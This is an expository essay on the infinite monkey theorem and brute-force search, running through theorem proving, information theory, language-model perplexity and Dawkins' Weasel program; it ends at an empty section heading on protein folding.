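# Brute-force search in open-ended environments and the typing-monkeys argument

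## The typing monkeys and what a blind search costs

The infinite monkey theorem is a result in probability theory. In its popular form, a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely (with probability 1) type the complete works of Shakespeare. The monkey stands for any device that produces symbols at random, and Shakespeare's works stand for any text chosen beforehand.

Outside probability theory, the monkeys mostly turn up in arguments about search, which is finding something by trying possibilities until one works, as a thief does with the combinations on a safe or a computer does when looking for a proof. The search space is the set of all candidates or action sequences that a search could try. Brute-force search tries candidates in a fixed or random order, with no knowledge of which are likelier to work, and the monkeys are a familiar example. Some people cite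 them to show that enough computing will find anything. Others cite them to show that search can never replace intelligence, since producing a single page would take longer than the stars will last. Neither conclusion follows from the theorem. Whether a search will solve a given problem depends on details such as what the searcher already knows and the consequences of a failed attempt. The monkey example relies on unstated assumptions about these details, some of which make search look weaker than it is and others stronger.

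### The theorem

Take a typewriter with *m* keys and a target text of *n* characters. Suppose the monkey hits every key with equal chance at every stroke, whatever it has hit before. The first character is then right with probability 1/*m*, and so is the second, and because the strokes are independent the probabilities multiply. The chance of typing the whole target in one try is

$$p = \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^n = m^{-n}.$$

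One try fails with probability $1-p$. All of *N* independent tries fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

However small *p* is, $1-p$ is below 1, so repeatedly multiplying it by itself gives a result that shrinks towards zero. The chance of success therefore rises towards 1 as *N* grows.

For the word "banana" and a typewriter with 50 keys, *p* is 1 in $50^6$, or 1 in 15,625,000,000. The monkey's chance of having typed the word is 0.006% after a million tries, 47% after ten billion, and 99.8% after a hundred billion. When *p* is small, the chance of success is close to $1-e^{-Np}$, which depends only on the product *Np*. When *Np* is far below 1, the chance is roughly *Np*. When *N* reaches $m^n$, which is also the average number of tries up to the first success, the chance is about 63%.

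If a monkey types without pause, the target can begin at any keystroke, not just at every sixth one. Woodcock and Falletta worked out this version exactly in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (2024). They count the ways of placing the target once in a long run of keystrokes, subtract the runs they have counted twice (in five coin flips, the run HHTHH contains HH in two places), add back what they have now subtracted too often, and so on. For long targets, the average wait is again about $m^n$ keystrokes. With *M* monkeys typing at once, the wait is *M* times shorter.

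The theorem requires the monkey to have a nonzero chance of pressing every key that the target needs. Real monkeys may not meet this condition. Kontoyiannis (2025), in *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, describes an experiment at Plymouth University in which six macaques had a keyboard for a month. They produced five pages, mostly of the letter S, and the lead male hit the machine with a stone. Mike Phillips, who directed the university's institute of digital arts, concluded that monkeys "are not random generators". If a typist never presses H, then *p* for *Hamlet* is exactly zero, and $1-(1-0)^N$ is zero for every *N*, so even infinite time doesn't help.

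### Borel's monkeys and the two morals

Writers usually credit the image to the French mathematician Émile Borel, though some credit the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley. In *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité*, Borel (1913) imagined a million monkeys typing at random for ten hours a day and, after a year, having produced exact copies of the books in the world's richest libraries. (Plus Magazine dates his monkeys to 1909.) He used them to illustrate extreme improbability in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the behaviour of gases from the average motion of their molecules. Strictly speaking, the theory allows all the air in a room to gather in one half of it. Borel wanted readers to see that they could safely ignore this possibility, because a visible breach of the laws of statistical mechanics is even less likely than the monkeys' absurdly unlikely success.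 People usually quote a shortened version of the passage, which reads as though he expected the monkeys to succeed.

The English astronomer Arthur Eddington used the same comparison in 1928. He imagined "an army of monkeys" typing all the books in the British Museum, and he too considered this more likely than the molecules of a gas all returning to one half of their vessel.

The typing monkeys were first used to illustrate something that never happens. With the popular theorem, they became an argument that anything will happen given enough time. Lysator's *Infinite-Monkey Theorem*, an entry from a dictionary of programmers' slang, records the theorem's half-serious use to justify brute force, on the grounds that with enough resources "any technical challenge becomes a one-banana problem".

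The argument is much older than typewriters. Cicero argued that letters thrown on the ground would never fall into the order of the *Annals* of the poet Ennius. He doubted, in the translation reprinted in Today I Found Out's *That Time Someone Actually Tested the Infinite Monkey Theorem* (2020), "whether fortune could make a single verse of them". According to Scientific American, Cicero was wrong from a mathematical point of view. That is true if the number of throws is unlimited, but he was right for any number that anyone could make. One verse of 40 letters, in his alphabet of 21, takes about $8 \times 10^{52}$ throws on average. At a billion throws a second, that is more than $10^{36}$ years, while the universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old.

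### The price of blind typing

Both camps can accept the theorem, then, and the disagreement is over *N*. If a machine replaces the monkey and makes a billion tries a second with 27 keys (the lower-case letters and a space), it takes 2.4 days on average to produce a given string of 10 characters. A string of 12 takes nearly five years, and one of 15 takes about 94,000 years. A string of 20, two characters longer than "to be or not to be", takes about $10^{12}$ years, or roughly a hundred times the age of the universe.

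Each extra character multiplies the wait by 27, so a machine 27 times as fast reaches only one character further in the same time, and a machine a million times as fast reaches about four. Buying more computers therefore doesn't make a blind search practical once the target is more than slightly out of range. Blind search works well on short targets for the same reason. An attacker who can test guesses at that speed would find a file's password of five lower-case letters in about a hundredth of a second.

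*Hamlet* has around 130,000 letters. Ignoring spaces and punctuation, the chance of typing it in one try on 26 keys is 1 in $3.4 \times 10^{183,946}$. Kontoyiannis includes spaces, assumes the monkey types at ordinary human speed, and calculates an average wait of $10^{232,784}$ years. Counting punctuation as well lowers the chance to less than 1 in $10^{360,000}$. These figures differ by tens of thousands of orders of magnitude, but the conclusion is the same. The physicists Charles Kittel and Herbert Kroemer, whom Kontoyiannis quotes, called the probability of *Hamlet* "zero in any operational sense".

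In 2003, an online project called the Monkey Shakespeare Simulator began generating random text and comparing it with Shakespeare's plays. Its best-known match was the first 24 characters of a scene from *Henry IV*, which the project estimated took about $2.7 \times 10^{39}$ simulated monkey-years.

Woodcock and Falletta, of the University of Technology Sydney, asked what the monkeys could type with the time and resources available in the universe. They assumed about 200,000 chimpanzees, the present world population, each pressing one key a second, day and night, on a 30-key keyboard. Each chimpanzee works for a billion seconds, or just over 30 years, and is then replaced, so the number stays constant until the heat death of the universe, the final state in which no usable energy remains. They place this $10^{100}$ years from now.

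| Target text | Average keystrokes needed | Chance within one chimpanzee's life | Chance before the heat death |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | $2.2 \times 10^{10}$ | about 5% | practically certain |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | $9.4 \times 10^{33}$ | about $10^{-25}$ | practically certain |
| *Curious George*, a children's book of about 1,800 words | about $10^{15,155}$ | about $10^{-15,146}$ | about $6.4 \times 10^{-15,043}$ |
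| Shakespeare's complete works | about $10^{7,448,366}$ | about $10^{-7,448,357}$ | about $6.4 \times 10^{-7,448,254}$ |

The most important jump is between the second row and the third. On these assumptions, the chimpanzees make about $6.4 \times 10^{112}$ keystrokes before the universe ends. Setting that equal to $30^n$ gives *n* of about 76, so they could expect to produce a target only about one line long. Replacing every chimpanzee with a machine that types a billion characters a second would add only six characters. The assumed typing speed, population size and date of the heat death hardly matter, because they all enter through *N*, while the length of the target is in the exponent.

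Woodcock has said, as Smithsonian Magazine reports, that the theorem is true but has "no relevance to our own universe". The calculation supports him for blind typists and long texts. The paper's final conclusion, that monkey labour could never replace human endeavour as a source of scholarship or creativity, is less well supported, and readers can easily extend it from monkeys to search in general. Woodcock and Falletta calculated the odds for a typist who knows nothing and must produce one exact text. The odds would be different for a typist who knew some English, or for one whose reader would accept any good play.

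### The British Museum algorithm

The typing-monkeys argument entered artificial intelligence almost at the field's beginning. In the mid-1950s, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looks for proofs in elementary logic. They took its problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from a few logical axioms.

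A proof in this system is a sequence of expressions, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or the result of applying one of a few rules to expressions already obtained. One rule, for example, permits replacing a variable with a new expression wherever that variable occurs. The rules determine which steps are legal but don't indicate which to take. A very simple way to prove a theorem is to write out every possible proof, shortest first, and stop when one ends in the desired expression. Newell, Shaw and Simon named this procedure the British Museum algorithm, in reference to the typing monkeys and their library. Unlike the monkeys, it produces only legal steps, but it doesn't use the target to choose them, so it is brute-force search by the definition above.

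In papers from 1957 and 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated how much computation an exhaustive search for proofs would need. The first 1,000 proofs it generated would include proofs of six of the sixty or so theorems in the relevant chapter of *Principia*. Proving all of them might require generating a hundred million proofs, which might take hundreds of thousands of years on the computers of the day. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) estimated that exhaustive search would take "hundreds or even thousands of years" to prove single theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

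The Logic Theorist, given the chapter's first 52 theorems in order, proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the rest took up to five minutes, and a few took between 15 and 45. Two methods reduced the search considerably. The program first selected theorems that resembled the problem in form, such as having the same number of variables, so it tried substitutions in only about a tenth of the theorems it had stored. It also worked backwards from the goal. For example, if the goal is "r implies (r or r)" and the program is considering the axiom "p implies (q or p)", a blind procedure would try one expression after another in place of p. The Logic Theorist compared the first variable in each line, which was enough to determine that p had to become r for the axiom to be useful.

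It also kept every theorem it proved, which could help it prove later ones. With all the earlier results in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. It failed with only the axioms, but succeeded in fifteen minutes when the researchers added a single earlier theorem as a hint. Extra theorems could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems available, because they led to so many dead ends, and 15 minutes with just the axioms and one well-chosen theorem.

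Newell and colleagues concluded that the Logic Theorist's success came from selective search and owed nothing to "brute force" speed. That seems right about the program, but it needs two corrections as a lesson about brute force.

Faster machines can make some exhaustive searches feasible. In 1958, the JOHNNIAC computer performed about 15,000 operations a second. If "hundreds of thousands of years" means 300,000, the exhaustive search would have taken it about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would finish in under two days, though memory might be a problem. Producing *Hamlet* by random typing is still out of reach, but it is hard to tell the two cases apart without calculating how many operations each needs.

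The other correction came from the logician Hao Wang. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a program for an IBM 704 that proved all 52 theorems the Logic Theorist had attempted. It took under five minutes, most of which went on reading input and printing. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Hao Wang, 1960) compares the two programs. The Logic Theorist had needed 12 minutes to prove Theorem 2.45, and Wang's program took about 3 seconds. On Theorem 2.31 the Logic Theorist had given up after 23 minutes, and Wang's program found a proof in about 6 seconds. The programs ran on different machines, so the ratios between these times mean little, but it is harder to explain away the fact that the Logic Theorist proved only 38 of the 52 theorems.

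Wang's program used no heuristics. It wrote each statement as a list of assumptions and a list of conclusions, then removed the logical connectives ("and", "or", "not", "implies") one at a time, from the left. Every removal leaves something simpler, so the process must end. If every remaining line then has a letter that appears on both sides, the statement is a theorem, and otherwise it is not. Theorem 2.45, "if not (P or Q), then not P", reduces in three steps to a line with P on both sides. Like the British Museum algorithm, the procedure is systematic and comes with a guarantee, but it starts from the statement to be proved and stays close to it. Wang wrote that it "seems hardly just" to show the superiority of heuristics by "choosing a particularly inefficient algorithm".

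He had a point that applies well beyond logic. The size of a search space depends partly on how someone sets out the problem. The thousands of years came from one way of listing proofs, and a better way of setting out the same problem eliminated nearly all of that time.

### Generators, verifiers and heuristics

Newell, Shaw and Simon also supplied much of the vocabulary for describing a search. *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, another of their 1958 papers, describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, combinations, and someone trying them one after another will need about $5 \times 10^{19}$ attempts on average.

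The generator proposes candidates, and the verifier decides whether a candidate is a solution. For the safe, the generator is the person turning the dials. In other searches it may be a monkey, a procedure that lists proofs in order, or a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given passage. The safe's door is an excellent verifier because it either opens or stays shut. Proof checkers, software tests, learned scores and human judges are also verifiers, but some are much more trustworthy than others.

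Now suppose the safe is defective, and each dial gives a faint click when it reaches its correct setting. The thief can settle the dials one at a time, at about 50 attempts each, and open the door after some 500. The possible combinations are the same as before, but the thief can now follow the rule of leaving a dial where it clicks. If worn parts sometimes click at the wrong number, the rule can mislead, but it will still be well worth following. Such a rule is a heuristic, which steers search towards promising candidates without guaranteeing success. Wang complained that the word often means nothing more than a partial method with no guarantee, which is roughly how people use it now. The Logic Theorist's 14 failures illustrate the lack of a guarantee.

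With both a safe and a theorem of *Principia*, the permitted moves and the test of success are also set before the search begins, and a wrong attempt wastes only time. Much of what people would like search to do takes place in open-ended environments, where nobody has fully laid down the possible actions, the goals or the tests of success in advance, and where attempts have lasting effects. Opening a restaurant in a small town is an example. No list exists of everything the owner could try. What counts as doing well may change over the first year, for example from full tables to a profit or to a life with free evenings. People in town will remember a bad opening night, so the owner's second attempt will start with a damaged reputation.

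### What the monkey picture assumes

The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ holds for the monkeys because of the story's setup. Six features of the story matter when someone uses it to argue about another search.

1. The keystrokes are blind. Every key is equally likely at every moment, so that after "to be or not to b" the monkey is no more inclined to type E than Q. Any knowledge of the language, however slight, raises *p*, and over a long text the gains multiply.

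2. There is one exact target. Most problems have more than one acceptable answer, and sometimes a great many. The effect on the odds is real but easy to overrate. Suppose any 20-character stretch of Shakespeare would do, wherever in the works it begins. That makes about five million targets, and the billion-a-second machine now needs some 270,000 years where it needed $10^{12}$.

3. Partial success earns nothing. A *Hamlet* with one wrong letter counts the same as five pages of S, and the monkey learns nothing from either. This is the safe without the clicks.

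4. Recognition is free and faultless. Somebody always notices when *Hamlet* comes out of the machine, and the story charges nothing for the reading. Borel had illiterate foremen gather and bind the pages, so in his version nobody could have noticed. And as Lysator points out, the monkeys will also type all the incorrect versions. With 26 keys and 130,000 letters there are 3.25 million versions with exactly one wrong letter, each as likely to turn up as the right one.

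5. Attempts are free and endless. Woodcock and Falletta put a limit on the time, but even they left the chimpanzees' food out of the reckoning. A failed page also does no harm: the next one begins as if nothing had happened, which is what allows the failure probabilities to multiply. A surgeon looking for the right operation on a single patient cannot reason this way.

6. The keyboard is fixed, and it has all the right keys. Every character of *Hamlet* is there before the first stroke, so the search space, however enormous, does contain the answer. A searcher in an open-ended environment has no such assurance. The instrument that would settle the matter may not exist yet, or the winning move may be one that nobody has thought to put on the list, and then *p* is zero and more attempts from the same list will never find it.

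## Measuring what the generator already knows

When the tries in a search are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*, the average number of tries needed, *T*, depends only on *q*. The searcher always makes one try, and with probability $1-q$ it fails, leaving an average of *T* more to go. So $T = 1 + (1-q)T$, which gives $T = 1/q$.

For a blind monkey and one exact text, *q* is $m^{-n}$. In general it is

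$$q=\sum_{y \in G} P(y),$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that the generator proposes candidate *y*, and *G* is the set of all candidates that count as solutions. A search therefore gets cheaper if the generator puts more probability on the solutions, or if more candidates count as solutions. The monkey story rules out both.

### What a bit is worth

Information theory measures improbability in bits. An event of probability *P* carries $-\log_2 P$ bits of surprise, so a coin flip carries one bit and a random keystroke on 27 equally likely keys carries about 4.75. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprise of a text is the sum of the surprises of its characters. A text with *S* bits of surprise takes $2^S$ tries on average, and the expected number of tries halves with each bit that the generator's knowledge removes.

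A typist who hits 27 keys with equal probability, one for each lower-case letter and one for the space, has a 1 in $10^{143}$ chance of typing a particular 100-character English sentence in one try. That corresponds to about 475 bits. A typist who knows only which letters tend to follow each pair of letters does much better. Claude Shannon estimated the surprise of English for such a typist at 3.1 bits per character, which raises the chance to 1 in $10^{93}$.

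In 1951 Shannon estimated how unpredictable English is to people who know the language. He had volunteers read part of a passage and guess each next character until they got it right. Predictable text takes fewer guesses, so he used the counts to calculate lower and upper bounds on the entropy, or average information per character. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, gives these bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, and argues from simulations that the true value is 1.1 or less. The usual round number is one bit per character. At that rate the 100-character sentence carries 100 bits, and a typist who knows English as well as people do has a 1 in $2^{100}$ chance of producing it, or about 1 in $10^{30}$.

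Such a typist is like a monkey whose typewriter has only two keys, one of them always right. This cuts the number of tries by a factor of $10^{113}$, to about $10^{30}$. At a billion tries a second, that would still take about $4 \times 10^{13}$ years, some 3,000 times the age of the universe. Knowing English makes the texts within reach almost five times as long. Woodcock and Falletta's chimpanzees would get to about a paragraph (375 characters) before the heat death of the universe, instead of a line (76 characters).

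Knowledge can also make a search worse. The probabilities of all the possible next characters add up to 1, so a typist who favours some must type others less often. Someone who gives U a 99% chance after Q, and divides the rest equally among the other 26 keys, will follow the Q of "Qantas" with an A once in 2,600 tries, while a monkey typing at random will do so once in 27. For the same reason, using English spelling as a guide makes it harder to guess a randomly generated password.

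### Language models as predictors

Language models now play Shannon's guessing game, and they are more convenient than volunteers because a model gives a probability for every possible continuation. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For a text of *N* tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the model's average surprise is

$$h = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

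where each *P* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Researchers call this average the cross-entropy or log-perplexity. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. A model that writes at random from its own probabilities produces the exact text with probability $e^{-Nh}$, so it needs $e^{Nh}$ tries on average. The number $e^h$, the perplexity, is the size of the keyboard that would make a blind monkey's task equally hard.

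Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories from Reddit. At three to four characters per token, that is about one bit per character, in line with Shannon's estimate.

The figure depends on the kind of writing and how much text precedes it. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports tests of four models with up to about 10,000 characters of preceding text. In many kinds of writing, the surprise kept falling as the preceding text grew longer, so the last page of a long document takes fewer attempts to hit than the first. Surprise was considerably higher for poetry than for web pages or Wikipedia articles, which suggests that Shakespeare's verse would be harder to hit.

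### OpenAI's measurements

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its own models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the measure as a common yardstick for developers. The data cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had held out of training (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 in 2026. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the figures as averages of natural logarithms, so they are in nats per token. The drop is equivalent to going from a keyboard with about 2.7 equally likely keys to one with about 2.1.

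That looks like a modest change, but it applies to every token:

| Length of a typical passage | Chance of producing it exactly, at 0.99 | At 0.76 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| 100 tokens | 1 in $10^{43}$ | 1 in $10^{33}$ | $10^{10}$ times |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 in $10^{430}$ | 1 in $10^{330}$ | $10^{100}$ times |

Most of the gain is recent. Cotra and Denain estimate that loss fell by about 0.022 nats per token a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. For a 1,000-token passage, a year's fall makes the exact text about four billion times more likely at the old rate and about $10^{68}$ times more likely at the new rate.

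The curve has some weak points. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a passage is 990 nats, its log-perplexity is 0.99 when the passage is cut into 1,000 tokens and 1.1 when it is cut into 900 longer ones, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to make longer tokens, so an uncorrected change would probably understate progress rather than exaggerate it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. The blog doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

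Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their surprise per token without making them better predictors. Surprise per character would be a fairer measure.

A larger difficulty is that predicting text is different from solving problems. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 scores about the same as GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes the progress of those years almost entirely to training after the initial stage of text prediction, and to models that reason before answering. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the effect on 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026.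 Among models that predicted text equally well, scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of improvement of the best downloadable models. Ivanov also gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

Much of this happens because log-perplexity is an average over tokens. Imagine a program of 1,000 tokens that works only if one particular token is right. One model gives that token a probability of 1/2, another gives it 1/1,000, and they agree on everything else. The second model needs 500 times as many tries, but its log-perplexity is higher by only 0.006, too little to notice on a chart. Log-perplexity therefore predicts quite reliably how many tries a model needs to produce an exact text, but the number it needs to find a solution can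 depend on a few tokens that hardly affect the average.

### Any good play instead of *Hamlet*

At 0.76 nats per token, the chance of producing a typical 1,000-token passage of code exactly is still 1 in $10^{330}$. A language model could still write a working program of that length by sampling, because the program can have other variable names, another order of steps or another method altogether. The exact-target error is to mistake the odds of one particular success for the odds of succeeding. A bridge player would make the same error by arguing that a deal never happened because the odds against their exact 13-card hand were 635 billion to one.

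How much does it help to accept more? Suppose a typist knows English perfectly, at one bit per character. Nearly all the long texts this typist produces then have a probability close to $2^{-n}$, where *n* is the number of characters. Since the probabilities add up to 1, there must be about $2^n$ such texts. For 100 characters that is $10^{30}$ plausible pieces of English, out of $10^{143}$ possible strings. These numbers give the chance of success per try in four different searches:

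| | 100 characters | 130,000 characters, about the length of *Hamlet* |
|---|---|---|
| Blind typist, one exact text | 1 in $10^{143}$ | 1 in $10^{186,077}$ |
| Blind typist, any plausible English | 1 in $10^{113}$ | 1 in $10^{146,943}$ |
| Informed typist, one exact text | 1 in $10^{30}$ | 1 in $10^{39,134}$ |
| Informed typist, any plausible English | close to 1 | close to 1 |

Neither change is enough by itself, but together they remove the difficulty. That is also why accepting any 20-character stretch of Shakespeare helped the blind machine so little. Five million targets shorten the search by only 22 bits, or between four and five keystrokes, whereas the number of plausible English texts doubles with every added character.

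The third row shows why even an excellent predictor won't reproduce *Hamlet* by chance. The play is only one of about $10^{39,134}$ equally plausible texts. A language model may still print long stretches of it from memory, because its training data contained many copies and it continues "to be or not to b" with near certainty. Scheibner and colleagues could keep memorized text out of their measurements by using dated BBC news articles published too late to be in the models' training data.

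Ventura and Brown, in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, approach the same question through density, the share of all candidates that are acceptable. Of the 17,576 strings of three letters, 1,340 are words in the Scrabble dictionary, so a monkey typing at random produces one about every 13 tries. Their second example is the Library of Babel, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges, which holds every possible book of 410 pages. Even if a book only has to consist of real words, in any order, by a rough estimate one in $10^{655,980}$ qualifies. Blind search is hopeless unless acceptable candidates are dense, and density usually collapses as the candidates get longer.

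Their argument is sound up to this point, but they then call language modelling a creative dead end because training fits a model to existing texts. A model that fits English well spreads its probability over roughly $10^{30}$ sentences of 100 characters, and people have written hardly any of them, so most of what it generates at that length will be new. The search depends on how much of the probability falls on texts worth having, which nobody can calculate for good plays. If one plausible play in a million is good, then *q* is one in a million and the search takes a million drafts, which a computer can easily generate but a person would struggle to read.

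Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give the question a mathematical form. A model's cross-entropy has two parts. One is the entropy of the text itself, which reflects how many different things a writer might reasonably put next. The other is the divergence, the extra surprise that comes from the model's errors. Anyone who wants one exact text pays for both. If any good answer will do, and if writers like those in the training data would succeed reasonably often, the variety costs nothing and only the errors matter. Under that condition, Chen and colleagues show that it is enough to draw about

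$$N \approx \exp\left(\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

answers and keep the best, where *D* is the divergence over a whole answer and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in the success rate that one is willing to accept.

The formula is too pessimistic about long answers. *D* usually grows with the length of the answer, but it is an average, and a few badly misjudged answers can dominate it. Chen and colleagues prove that success depends instead on the share of good answers that the model makes at least *N* times rarer than they should be. When they trained small models on a graph-reasoning task, *D* rose in proportion to answer length, but this share didn't rise. They also found that further training could keep lowering *D* while the share got worse, so the model with the better log-perplexity was sometimes the worse one to draw many answers from.

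### Monkeys that type programs

A monkey can also do better without knowing any English if its typewriter is connected to a computer that runs whatever it types. Suppose the target is the string "abab…", 100 characters long. A monkey typing on 27 keys has a 1 in $10^{143}$ chance of producing it directly, the same as for any other string of that length. The 14-character Python program `print("ab"*50)` also produces it, and a monkey using a keyboard with the 95 usual symbols has a chance of about 1 in $5 \times 10^{27}$ of typing that program. If the string is doubled to 200 characters, the chance of typing it directly falls to about 1 in $10^{286}$, but the program needs only one more character.

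In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a general definition. Let the monkey type random zeros and ones into a universal computer *U*, one that can run any program. The algorithmic probability of a string *x* is the chance that the computer prints *x*:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over all programs *p* that print *x*, and $|p|$ is the length of *p* in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs count for most. Strings with a pattern become likely and patternless ones stay rare, although nobody has told the monkey which patterns to expect. The choice of computer does build in some knowledge, because a language with a built-in command for prime numbers makes the primes cheap.

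Most strings gain nothing from this, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. *Hamlet* lies in between, since its grammar and vocabulary have patterns but no known short rule generates the play. The obvious program contains a compressed copy and instructions for unpacking it. Prediction and compression are two aspects of one skill, as Pachocki notes, because a text that carries *S* bits of surprise for a predictor can be compressed to about *S* bits. At one bit per character, the compressed *Hamlet* takes some 130,000 bits. The programming monkey therefore has the same 1 in $10^{39,134}$ chance as the typist who knows English, reduced further by the need to type the unpacking instructions.

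Nobody can compute $M(x)$ exactly, since some programs run forever and no general method can tell which. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that avoids the trouble by rationing time. It proceeds in rounds. In round *k*, it runs every program of up to *k* bits for $2^{k-|p|}$ steps and checks whatever comes out, so that a program one bit longer gets half the time. An endless program uses up its ration and does no further harm. If some program of length *l* finds and checks a solution in *t* steps, Levin's search will succeed within about

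$$4 \times 2^{l} \times t$$

steps, provided that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the rations in each round from adding up to more than $2^k$.

For any problem whose solutions a computer can check, this search is within a constant factor of the fastest program that solves it, even if nobody knows what that program is. But the constant can be enormous. If the right program needs 1,000 steps and the computer runs a billion steps a second, the search takes at most about two seconds for a 20-bit program, 26 days for a 40-bit program, and 75,000 years for a 60-bit program. Sixty bits is roughly nine characters on an ordinary keyboard. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the method instead of the length of the answer, which is a huge improvement for problems with very short methods and no help with the rest.

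Ventura and Brown recommend a similar search for programs. They regard the most valuable objects as those with short programs that take a long time to run, since a short, fast program makes only trivial things. Under Levin's formula, doubling a program's running time lengthens the search exactly as much as adding one bit to the program. A page of code is enough to solve checkers by examining every position, but Ventura and Brown put the number of positions at about $5 \times 10^{20}$, and at a billion a second that takes 16,000 years even for someone who already has the program. They acknowledge a further problem with works of art, which is that Levin's method has to check every output, and a computer probably can't calculate whether a work of art is any good.

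A language model is a program too, with billions of adjustable numbers, and a blind search through programs would never reach one. Developers find those numbers by repeatedly changing them slightly in whichever direction improves the prediction of the next token. This works only because a model that predicts a little better gets a slightly better score, whereas the typing monkeys get no credit for partial progress.

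## Whether partial progress shows, and arguments from the size of the space

A monkey that types *Hamlet* with one wrong letter has failed, and it gets no hint of how close it came. Simon's safe, with its ten dials of 100 settings each, shows how much such a hint is worth. A thief needs about $5 \times 10^{19}$ tries on average if the safe is silent, and about 500 if every dial clicks at its correct setting. For *k* dials with *m* settings each, the averages are roughly

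$$\frac{m^k}{2}\ \text{without clicks} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{km}{2}\ \text{with clicks.}$$

At one try a second, the silent safe takes 1.6 trillion years and the clicking safe a little over eight minutes.

Many real searches fall in between. Suppose the safe clicks only when two neighbouring dials are both right. The thief then has five pairs to find, each with 10,000 settings, and finishes in about 25,000 tries, or seven hours. If the safe clicks only when the first five dials are all right, the thief faces two searches of $10^{10}$ combinations, which take about 300 years. The safe has $10^{20}$ combinations in every case, but the time needed depends on how many dials the thief must get right together before it clicks.

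### The Weasel program

The biologist Richard Dawkins made a similar point about evolution with a short computer program, described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program's target is a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". Each of the line's 28 characters could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are $27^{28}$, or about $10^{40}$, strings of that length. A blind typist making a billion tries a second would need about $4 \times 10^{23}$ years.

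Dawkins's program starts from a random string. It makes many copies, with occasional random errors, and compares each copy with the target. The copy with the most matching characters becomes the parent of the next generation. The three runs Dawkins reported took 43, 64 and 41 generations.

To see why the program is so fast, suppose it makes 100 copies per generation and retypes each character at random with a probability of 5%. A random string starts with about one correct character. Each copy then has roughly a 5% chance of gaining a correct character without losing the one it has, so about five of the 100 copies improve, and the program advances in nearly every generation. Progress slows towards the end. With 27 characters correct, a copy has a 1 in 540 chance of fixing the last one and about a 1 in 4 chance of leaving the others unchanged, so the last step takes about 20 generations. By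 this rough calculation, the whole run takes about 80 generations, so the program finds the line after trying about 8,000 of the $10^{40}$ possible strings.

The obvious objection to the Weasel program is that it contains the answer. Whoever writes the comparison step must already have the line from *Hamlet*, and could just print it. Dawkins warned that the example misleads in this respect, because evolution has no distant target. The program shows that a search is fast if it can keep partial successes, but not that a given problem offers any. The safe is a better model, because its clicks come from the mechanism and the thief can hear them without knowing the combination. In any other search, it matters whether someone who doesn't have the answer can tell that one failed attempt is better than another.

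Living things get this kind of feedback from survival and reproduction. Creationists' odds of $10^{77}$ or $10^{150}$ to one against a working protein assume that the whole protein appears in a single step. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this to arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% alike, so making the green one from the red one takes only a few changes, though making it from nothing would be wildly improbable. Gyges adds that evolution can make gradual improvements but not large jumps. If every intermediate version were useless, a species would get no feedback on partial progress, like the thief with the silent safe.

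### How proteins find their shape

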